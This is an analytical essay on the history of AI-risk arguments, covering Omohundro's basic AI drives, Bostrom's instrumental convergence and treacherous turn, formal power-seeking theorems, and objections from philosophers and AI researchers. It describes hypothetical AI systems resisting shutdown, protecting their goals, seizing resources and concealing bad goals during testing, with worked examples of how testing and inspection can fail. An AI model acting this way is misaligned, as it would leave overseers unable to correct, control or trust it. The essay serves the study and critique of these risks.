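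Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examined what happens when such an agent can influence what it is taught. Suppose the designers told the controller to accept the word of whoever answers its question. The factory manager is certain to say that only output matters, and the mayor is certain to say that the town matters too. Asking the manager leads to a score of 100 and asking the mayor to a score of 60, so the controller asks the manager. Armstrong worked out when some types of agent have an incentive to steer the answer in this way, and described an "indifferent" agent that gains nothing by doing so. As far as he knew, nobody had formally addressed the problem before.

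## The argument that AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system would try to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, whether its objective was to increase factory output or win at chess. Its operators therefore could not rely on being able to switch it off. He posted the paper online in November 2007, but it is usually dated 2008 because it appeared that year in the proceedings of the first AGI conference.

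### The chess robot

Omohundro had ten minutes to present the paper in Memphis, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the plainest version of the argument. Ron Arkin, who had spoken about the ethics of military robots, suggested that some of his listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could be dangerous too. He compared a chess robot built without special precautions to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He said it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

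He began by loosely defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

This definition already excludes ordinary chess programs. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on the site of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it. The program searches only board positions, and being unplugged is not a board position, so the program cannot try to avoid it. A faster computer would only let it search more positions. This objection is correct, and it refutes the idea that a chess program would become dangerous merely by getting better at chess. But Omohundro's robot has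 a model of the world that includes its own plug. His argument therefore applies only to systems that can predict what will happen to themselves and their surroundings, which no chess machine of 2008 could do.

### Self-improvement and consistent preferences

Such a robot could change its own software and hardware. Improving its algorithms would help it in every later game, so few actions would be worth more to it. But a botched change that altered its goal could make it lose every later game. Omohundro concluded that the robot would study its own workings closely before changing them. It would also make its goals explicit, because its builders might have left them implicit in the code and its future versions would change themselves too.

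Omohundro considered two ways builders might try to stop a system from modifying itself. They could deny it access to its own code, or give it a kind of revulsion at changing itself. He expected both to fail, because a system with a reason to improve itself would try to get around them. It might build a second program to do computations it could not do itself, or add a new layer of software that it could rewrite without changing the original.

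The next step is from explicit goals to consistent ones. Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, this person drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. If each leg costs $50 in petrol, they end up where they began, $150 poorer and ready to set off again. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score Memphis above New York, New York above Chicago, and Chicago above Memphis.

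The expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, generalises the example. In Omohundro's summary, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Markets and natural selection push people and animals to remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A machine that examines its own design could look for all such weaknesses in advance, and would have a reason to remove any that were easy to fix. Omohundro uses this argument to move from AI systems of "any design" to the idealised expected utility maximiser.

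This step is weaker than it looks, because an inconsistent agent loses money only if it makes the losing trades. Bostrom later pointed out that an agent with incoherent beliefs is at little risk if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that it saves some effort by staying incoherent. Consistency also doesn't limit what an agent can prefer, so a robot that always prefers to obey its off switch can be perfectly consistent.

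### Protecting the goal and the machine

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, describes a robot that maximises expected utility, where utility is the amount of chess it plays. The robot resists an offer to change its utility function so that it also enjoys checkers, because it judges the change by its current goal and would end up playing less chess. A book-loving agent would have an even stronger reason to avoid an arsonist who wanted to reprogram it to burn books.

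Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored copy, so that the agent scores well by changing that copy. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. The most interesting exception came from Shulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its opponents, so that they believe it would carry out a threat even if doing so would set back its other goals.

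The argument about shutdown is that a chess-playing robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so almost any future in which it keeps running is better for its goal of playing chess. This holds even if the robot doesn't fear death or value its own existence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, said that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the argument to his friends, though some adults in Omohundro's audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

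The last part of the argument is that an AI system would seek resources, because space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any goal. A utility function that counts only chess gives no weight to whoever owned those resources before.

Omohundro called all of these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper is therefore a warning about careless design rather than a prediction that every AI system will behave this way. Omohundro doubted that barriers would contain a system whose goal gave it a reason to get past them. Builders would have to put the correction into the goal itself, and he ended his talk by calling for systems that include human values. That would require writing or learning a good objective, a problem nobody had solved.

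### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's 2012 article generalised the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom meant the thesis to make some of a superintelligence's behaviour predictable, even though the orthogonality thesis left open what its final goals would be.

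Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He remarked that people do not have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so spares them trouble that would interfere with their other goals. He meant this kind of reason, which an agent could recognise without feeling anything.

He listed five kinds of convergent goal, and his discussion includes exceptions to each.

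| Instrumental goal | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can go on working towards its final goal | The goal lies in the near future, or an exact copy can carry on |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will still pursue them | Others would offer better deals to an agent with different goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | It makes better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
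| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it returns |
| Acquiring resources | Physical projects need matter and energy | The agent lacks cheap means of getting them, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom thought that, for software, keeping the same goal might matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, provided the others have the same goal. His oddest example of an exception is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

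The alarming conclusions mostly concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Bostrom argued that such an agent could build self-replicating space probes and then acquire each additional star system with almost no extra effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra material for computers and defences. It would have reason to act against people because they would be both a possible threat and a supply of matter.

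Bostrom's thesis also depends on what it means for something to help achieve a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that the conclusion that AI systems would be dangerous doesn't follow whether helping means raising the probability of success or fitting the goal in some other sense.

### What a computer costs

Bostrom argued in a footnote that even an agent with a modest goal might acquire resources indefinitely. His example was an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it may go on acquiring them for further checks.

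A small calculation shows what this depends on. An agent has one task, and using more computers makes it more likely to succeed. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its expected score equals its chance of success. In the last column, the builders also deduct 0.005 from its score for every computer it uses.

| Computers | Chance of success | Score with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.895 |
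| 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

The agent takes a hundred computers when there is no charge, because 0.999 is more than 0.99, but stops at ten when there is a charge. Its goal is just as modest and it is just as intelligent in both cases. The argument therefore depends on the premise that taking extra resources does not make the agent do worse by its own objective.

The penalty can be small. Going from ten computers to a hundred adds 0.009 to the chance of success, or 0.0001 for each extra machine, so any higher penalty per computer keeps the agent from taking the extra ninety. If the penalty is above 0.01, the agent uses only one computer. But the builders must penalize the right things. An agent penalized for using computers but not electricity will limit its computers while still wasting electricity, much as the repaired factory controller protected the town but killed the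 fish.

The same calculation applies to shutdown. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will need the ten computers for other work and switch the agent off before it finishes. The agent's chance of success drops from 0.99 to 0.891, so disabling the switch is worth 0.099 to it. If its objective deducts more than that for tampering with the switch, the agent will leave it alone.

The argument that an AI would resist shutdown also depends on how long its task takes. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival helps only until the coffee arrives. An agent with far larger-scale goals would have a reason to keep running for much longer.

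### A proof about resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave the resource argument a mathematical form. They worked at MIRI and presented the paper at a workshop of a large AI conference. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region separately, and its utility is the sum of the scores it gives to the regions' final states. Resources from one region can make new actions possible in another. The agent always picks the best strategy available.

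Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region the agent doesn't care about, in the sense that every state of that region gets the same score. They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it may need some resources to start with but returns them all and produces more, as building solar panels does. If the agent can get a cheap lunch in the region, and the resources it gains let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

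A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region, but less than it cares about what the region's resources could add elsewhere. Suppose the region is a meadow, and the difference between its best and worst possible states is worth 4 points to the agent. If resources from the meadow would add 5 points elsewhere, the agent takes them under every optimal strategy. If they would add only 3, the theorem does not apply.

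The paper also describes a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, and can use one unit to flip a bit. It scores points for ones, and some regions count for more than others. When a region counts for nothing, the agent burns essentially all of it to make ones elsewhere. When the region does count, the agent burns some bits and turns the rest into ones, leaving at most one zero. In either case, people who lived in the region and valued its original pattern would lose it.

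Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer critics who expected a powerful AI to leave people alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. Even with abundant resources elsewhere, the agent in the model leaves a region alone only if it cares about what happens there or if taking the region's resources would use up more than it would gain. Likewise, it trades with people only while trade gains it more than force would.

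The proof is sound, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The agent can find the best of all possible strategies, which the authors admit makes it more or less omniscient. It also exists outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only crudely. The paper therefore supports Omohundro's claim about resources much better than his claim about shutdown. The authors concede that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found his argument obvious.

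### A proof about keeping options open

Shutdown is central to the best-known formal result, which comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consist of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A revised version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, so by then the argument had reached the mainstream literature.

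Bostrom had written of "a wide range of final goals" without saying how to count them. Turner and colleagues count them by taking any assignment of rewards to states, rearranging those rewards among the states in every possible way, and checking which action is best under each arrangement. An action "tends" to be optimal if it is best under at least as many arrangements as the alternative.

A hypothetical agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay forever in one of two places. The three possible endings carry rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown gets the 2 in two of them, so entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

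Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*,

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay at its current place in the room or move to the other place and stay there, its current place has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

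"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proved that when one of two choices leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more, that choice tends to give the agent more power. Under some further conditions, it also tends to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score. The result is not true by definition, because in one small environment in the paper's appendix, the move towards more power is best in only a third of cases.

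Turner and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their theorems, which concern optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Real systems rarely behave optimally. The theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites later papers that extended the results to some kinds of sub-optimal agent and to agents that learn their goals. The theorems also give every arrangement of rewards the same weight, although builders do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this too, but suspected that safe rewards might still be hard to specify.

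### Objections from philosophers

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. Gallow found that a rational agent has certain biases even if its basic desires are picked at random. It leans towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. It may also lean towards keeping its options open. But Gallow denied that this amounts to a bias towards disempowering people. Getting rid of them might close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with, and an agent can want to keep an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible.

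*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, challenges goal preservation more directly. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of reasoning about means and ends. That may be right about what rationality requires, but it makes little difference to the chess robot, because a machine that ranks futures by the amount of chess in them will still rank a future without chess last.

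The most detailed criticism is by Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that Bostrom's readers often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these claims supports a catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that it does not follow from the others. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without trying to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

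Thorstad also objects to the counting of states in the shutdown theorem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102. By the same reasoning, the agent should now tend to count sheep for ever. If agents would behave like this, builders could easily make them safe. But if a sensible agent would regard counting sheep as much the same as being off, we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states.

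Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding ten more crimes to his options wouldn't make it more likely either. He thinks an intelligent system with reasonably good training would be in a similar position.

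These are good objections to an argument from the number of possible goals, but they are weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which is about what pursuing a single goal requires. The chess robot would stay out of Dreamland because there is no chess there. Thorstad would have to reply that training will give capable systems enough concern for other things to hold them back. The theorems don't bear on that question, and his comparison with a decent human being assumes that the training has gone fairly well.

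The amount of concern needed to restrain an agent depends on what the agent stands to gain. In the meadow example, a concern worth at most 4 points could not protect the meadow from an agent that stood to gain 5, but it might have if the gain had been only 3. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which discusses Thorstad's treatment of the theorems, defends convergence in a similar way. It finds that power is a convergent goal under several formal definitions, though to different degrees. It also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so convergence will often fail to predict what the agent chooses. The paper argues that the prediction is more reliable when agents can expect a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with a mild concern for people might never find it worthwhile to steal one computer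 from them, but might still find it worthwhile to take everything if it could do so safely.

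## The argument that AI systems would deceive their overseers

A bad objective would matter much less if builders could catch it in time. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that they might not catch it by testing a system while it is weak and releasing it only if it behaves well, because good behaviour in testing may reveal little about how the system would behave when more capable. In the more alarming version of the argument, a capable system behaves well to avoid being corrected by its overseers.

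### From smiling faces to the treacherous turn

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes an AI that behaves well until it becomes powerful, but doesn't deceive anyone. He imagined Hibbard's machine, which values human smiles, in two stages. During development, the programmers are smarter than the machine and can rewrite its code without its consent. Later it is smarter than they are, and they can no longer do this. At first it does its tasks well because that is the only way it can produce smiles. Once it has its own advanced manufacturing, it can fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Its objective hasn't changed, but it has more options. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI "appears to work fine during development, but produces catastrophic results" once it outsmarts its programmers. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes this passage in order to attack it.

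The philosopher Colin Allen, in a response printed with the 2012 version of Yudkowsky's chapter, agreed that engineers can wrongly assume a system will work outside the contexts in which they tested it. But he thought this warning was about as useful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He also complained that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how it got there. The complaint is fair, because overseers would have their best chance of noticing a problem while the machine was still being developed.

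Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned deliberate deception in only one sentence of the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper. They wrote that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence" while they were still weak, because an AI could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it.

The fullest statement came four years later, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines driverless trucks and military drones whose early models crash or fire on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers make them smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a more general system and test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Anyone who objects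 beforehand is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were wrong, the trend is reassuring, and whole industries depend on going ahead.

Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it starts without warning to pursue its own goal. In his story, smarter AIs really are safer up to a certain level of ability, after which the trend reverses, and the researchers can't tell from the accident statistics where that level is.

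### What the argument assumes

The deliberate version has four premises:

1. The system has a goal that its overseers would reject.
2. It can model them well enough to know this.
3. It expects them to correct it or shut it down if the goal shows.
4. It can wait until they are no longer able to.

The factory controller's score is its total output over a one-month trial and the twelve months of ordinary use that follow. If it takes all 100 units of water during the trial, the town runs dry and the managers repair it so that it uses 60 a month from then on, for a total output of 100 + 12 × 60 = 820. If it uses 60 during the trial, the managers trust it with the valves and it takes 100 in every later month, for a total of 60 + 12 × 100 = 1,260. A controller that can predict these outcomes will therefore use only 60 units during the trial.

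The controller has an incentive to deceive only if its objective extends beyond the trial month and the managers later lose the ability to repair it. If the objective covers only the trial month, the controller openly takes 100 instead of 60. If the managers keep the valves and can still repair it after the trial, hiding gains it nothing. It uses 60 in the trial, 100 in the next month and 60 in each of the remaining eleven, for a total of 820 again. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with long-range goals whose overseers will at some point lose control, such as Bostrom's superintelligence.

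Builders might instead try to make a system that doesn't mind correction and so has no reason to deceive its overseers. Burden et al. summarise work by Soares and colleagues on why this is hard to do with a utility function. The system resists shutdown if shutdown scores too little, and tries to make its overseers press the shutdown button if it scores too much. If the builders set the score so that the system is indifferent to being shut down, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless the risks turn out very well.

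Bostrom warned against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. A system might not even need to survive if it expects its programmers to replace it with another that has a similar goal. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would draw the wrong lesson and trust its successor more. The example is ingenious, but it weakens the argument, since a breakdown can count as a sign of treachery just as good behaviour can.

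### False statements, failures to generalise and concealment

People use the word "deception" for at least three different things. The first is a false statement, which even a program with no goals can produce, for example by giving the wrong closing time for a shop because its list is out of date. The second is a failure to generalise, in which a system works under test conditions but not in use. The network in Yudkowsky's tank story failed in this way because it had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, but it concealed nothing from the Army. The third is strategic concealment, in which a system predicts that its overseers would object to its goal and behaves well for that reason.

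The number of false statements a system makes is poor evidence for or against a treacherous turn. The controller that uses 60 units during its trial can conceal its goal without telling the managers anything, and a system that isn't concealing a goal can still make thousands of false statements.

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes failure to generalise from concealment by what the system itself expects during testing. In both cases, the programmers expect at that stage that running the system will leave people better off than never switching it on, but it later leaves them worse off. A system that merely fails to generalise shares this expectation because it has not yet found the harmful option. If the system is concealing something, it already expects people to end up worse off.

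A single system can move from failing to generalise to concealing its aims. In Arbital's example, an AI that scores points for smiles discovers that it can produce them by tickling people, and its programmers change its code to stop this. Later it reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would raise its score much further. It remembers how the programmers reacted to the tickling, so it conceals this by leaving heroin alone and behaving as reassuringly as it can until they can no longer interfere.

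Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" covers cases with and without deceit. He describes an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and makes money until it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If the AI is already too strong for anyone to stop, it acts at once and has concealed nothing. If it can still be stopped, it deceives people by keeping the idea to itself.

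### What a passed test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is unsound, meaning that it has an unwanted goal, and that a sound system passes every test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are unsound and 900 are sound. If an unsound system passes each independent test half the time, its chance of passing five in a row is 1 in 32, so about 3 of the 100 get through. All 900 sound systems pass as well. After five passes, the chance that a system is unsound is

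(0.1 × 1/32) ÷ (0.1 × 1/32 + 0.9) ≈ 0.35%

It is correct to infer from the five tests that the system is almost thirty times less likely to be unsound. But if an unsound system always passes when somebody tests it, all 1,000 systems pass and 100 of them are still unsound. The chance that a system is unsound then stays at 10%, however many tests it passes.

A mixture of the two is perhaps more realistic. Suppose 20 of the 100 unsound systems conceal their goals perfectly, while the other 80 pass each test half the time. After five tests, all 20 concealers remain along with two or three of the others, and the chance that a remaining system is unsound falls to about 2.4%. Further testing cannot push it below about 2.2%. The tests also raise the concealers' share of the remaining unsound systems from one in five to nearly nine in ten.

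These sums hold only if the builders discard any system that fails, but they might well try to repair it. In the case where every unsound system passes each test half the time, about 97 of the 100 fail at least one of the five tests. If half the repairs remove the bad goal and the rest only hide it from the tests, as the programmers' ban on tickling did, about 48 systems go into use with their bad goals intact, along with the 3 that never failed. The chance that any one system in use is unsound is then about 5% instead of 0.35%. Arbital also notes that a project might find no system that meets its original standard and, after enough frustration, lower the standard.

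A system that doesn't know it is being tested can also pass every test if it fails only in conditions that the tests leave out. More varied tests can reveal this. A few photographs of tanks in sunshine, for example, would have exposed the network that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Further feedback can also help. Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote that by 2004 Hibbard had changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would keep training the machine to recognise happiness, which could correct a machine that had misunderstood what happiness is. But both remedies help much less against a system that can recognise a test and predict which answers will please people.

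### The early blunder

Goertzel's counterpart to the treacherous turn is called the "sordid stumble". He expected that a system without good values would show this before it became clever enough to fake them, because deceiving people convincingly is difficult. It requires an accurate model of what they expect, a consistent performance over a long period, and enough foresight to avoid the first revealing mistake. A system might well have a bad goal long before it had these abilities.

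The objection is strong, but much depends on how long this clumsy stage lasts. If an unsound system has an even chance of failing each test, overseers will catch about 97% of such systems when the stage lasts for five tests, but only half when it lasts for one.

One reply is that there may be no clumsy stage. A machine that values smiles may have no practical way to get them except by pleasing people until it is far more capable than they are. Until then it would have nothing to hide and would look more benevolent than most people, so its overseers would have no blunder to notice.

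Another reply is that the system will make mistakes, but people probably won't respond well to them. In Bostrom's story, investigators see plenty of accidents and conclude that the machines need to be smarter. In Arbital's story, the programmers correctly identify the tickling as a problem but fix only that, and the system learns from the incident what to conceal.

Neither reply shows that blunders would be rare. If unsound systems often failed visibly first, researchers would at least know that they had a general problem, even if they could not tell which systems had it. They would be in a much better position than the researchers in Bostrom's story, who see only good signs until the end. Which scenario is more realistic depends on how quickly capability grows and how early a system learns to recognise a test, both of which researchers could measure only in later models.

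Loosemore was even more optimistic. He argued that an advanced system would immediately detect the contradiction between its design and its programmers' intentions, and would modify itself to become safe. As with the dopamine drip, he assumed that a system that understood people's intentions would act on them. But a system also needs that understanding to hide a goal, because it has to know what its overseers would object to.

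### A hypothesis that fits all good behaviour

If concealment is possible, it is hard to see how anyone could show that it wasn't happening. Danaher's 2015 article *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* begins with the natural proposal to test an AI repeatedly in a realistic simulation and release it only if it seems benevolent. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI would seem benevolent too. Danaher, a law lecturer who has also written on the philosophy of religion, recognised a similarity between this reply and the arguments of sceptical theists.

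Some philosophers argue that God probably does not exist because the world contains suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire. Sceptical theists answer that people know too little to infer that the suffering has no purpose, since God might have reasons beyond their understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument has the same structure, because in both cases a much greater intellect may have reasons that people cannot see, so people cannot infer how things are from how they seem.

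Danaher allows that some evidence might satisfy Bostrom, but finds little sign of this in the book. Bostrom cites the treacherous turn as a problem for several proposals for controlling AI, and suggests that a system might even hide gains in its own abilities. Danaher sympathises with concern about AI risk and accepts that much of it could survive his criticism. But he argues that this scepticism may either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give another reason to share his fears.

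Arbital argues that there are particular reasons to expect an AI's behavior to change as it becomes more capable. It will have more options, and if it understands its overseers, it may have a motive to mislead them. By contrast, physicists reasonably assume that electrons will have the same mass next year, though nobody can prove it, because they have no particular reason to expect a change. Arbital compares testing a weak AI to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another. The samples may be informative if the barrels are similar, but they give no statistical guarantee about the second.

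This explains why good behaviour may be weak evidence of safety, but it does not make good behaviour evidence of danger. In the example, the tests left the estimated chance that a system is unsound at 10%, and they would also have left an initial estimate of 0.1% unchanged. The initial estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as the arguments about objectives and resources or experience with similar systems. Bostrom's reply to the testing proposal is therefore sound, but it does not support a high estimate of the risk.

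### Evidence other than behaviour

Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that people could look inside a system for evidence about what it is trying to do. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. This evidence would not depend on how the system behaved in any particular game.

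The proposal suits Deep Blue better than other designs because programmers wrote Deep Blue's search by hand. In Loosemore's preferred design, which uses many weak constraints, the basic elements may have no clear meaning of their own, so an inspector would have no single place to look. A trained neural network poses a similar difficulty. Allen had made a related point when he wrote that the risks might depend on whether superhuman AI came from explicit reasoning or from bottom-up processes.

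A system's history could also provide evidence. A record of what its builders rewarded could raise or lower the initial 10% before anyone ran a test. Evidence about its abilities could do the same, because a system that can plan only a few minutes ahead could not pretend to be friendly for a year. But Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might hide its abilities applies here too, and Arbital warns that a system might try to obscure its internal workings from its programmers.

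Such evidence does not have to be perfect. Suppose an inspection clears every sound system and catches half the unsound ones, even among those that pass every behavioural test. If a system had a 10% chance of being unsound, passing one inspection would lower that to about 5%. Passing five would lower it to about 0.35%, provided the inspections were independent and the system could not learn to defeat them.

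## Why most AI researchers were not worried

In 2010 no AI system had the long-range goals or the understanding of its overseers that a treacherous turn requires. The people who built AI systems knew this, and most of them thought the warnings were about a machine nobody knew how to build.

### The view from the workshop

The fullest statement of this position was Rodney Brooks's essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in November 2014, after newspapers had begun to report the warnings. Brooks, a roboticist whose former company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought that the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world, and he used it to show how little that was. The Roomba starts on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the suction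 system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it does not know that people exist or that it is in a house, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. Omohundro's chess robot had to be able to recognize that it had a plug and that somebody might pull it. The Roomba was a long way from that, and Brooks denied that deep learning had brought robots much closer. He accepted that the recent progress was real, but a network that could tell whether a picture showed a cat had no concept of cats as more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals of its own. He did not expect faster computers to supply the missing abilities. People had flown winged aircraft for over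 a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and they managed it by working out the mathematics of stalling.

Other researchers said much the same more briefly. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. In *Is AI scary?*, a post on a machine-learning group's blog hosted at Princeton, Dechter (2013) said he was "not remotely worried". He was answering a *New York Times* article by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, who had asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on machine intelligence being out of reach. Dechter had spent many months trying to create an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element and felt this made his pessimism about progress informed, though he chose not to explain it further.

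Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona did explain why he was not worried. He thought sixty years of AI had taught researchers that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". A program could beat anyone at chess, but nobody could give a home-help robot the common sense it would need. Cohen was quite sure that a machine able to understand what it read would far outdo people within days, weeks or months, but he thought building one was still "well beyond our grasp".

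Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that making a system reasonably intelligent was such an enormous challenge that making it friendly would be relatively easy. This is a stronger claim than Cohen's because it would remain a reason for calm even after somebody solved the problem of general intelligence.

Brooks's case is very strong as a description of the machines of the time but weaker as a reply to the outsiders, because he wrote about AI that is "intentionally evil" and they had warned about AI that is indifferent to people. His point about ability still holds for indifferent AI, since a machine that does not know houses exist cannot take one over.

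Brooks had weaker support for his dates. He cited a study by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and both tended to pick a date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that no one knows, which is a good reason to distrust a forecast of twenty years, but also a reason to distrust a forecast of centuries. Many of the dates predicted in the past had proved too early, which is some reason to expect a later date, but hardly one several hundred years later.

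### The AAAI panel

The field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had already examined the matter. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. The panel included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, all very prominent in the field, but none of the nine outsiders.

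After several months of email and telephone discussion, the panel's members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the then-new technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The chairs' interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomes the comparison on scientific responsibility but not on urgency. The biologists had faced rapid developments and had recently declared a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

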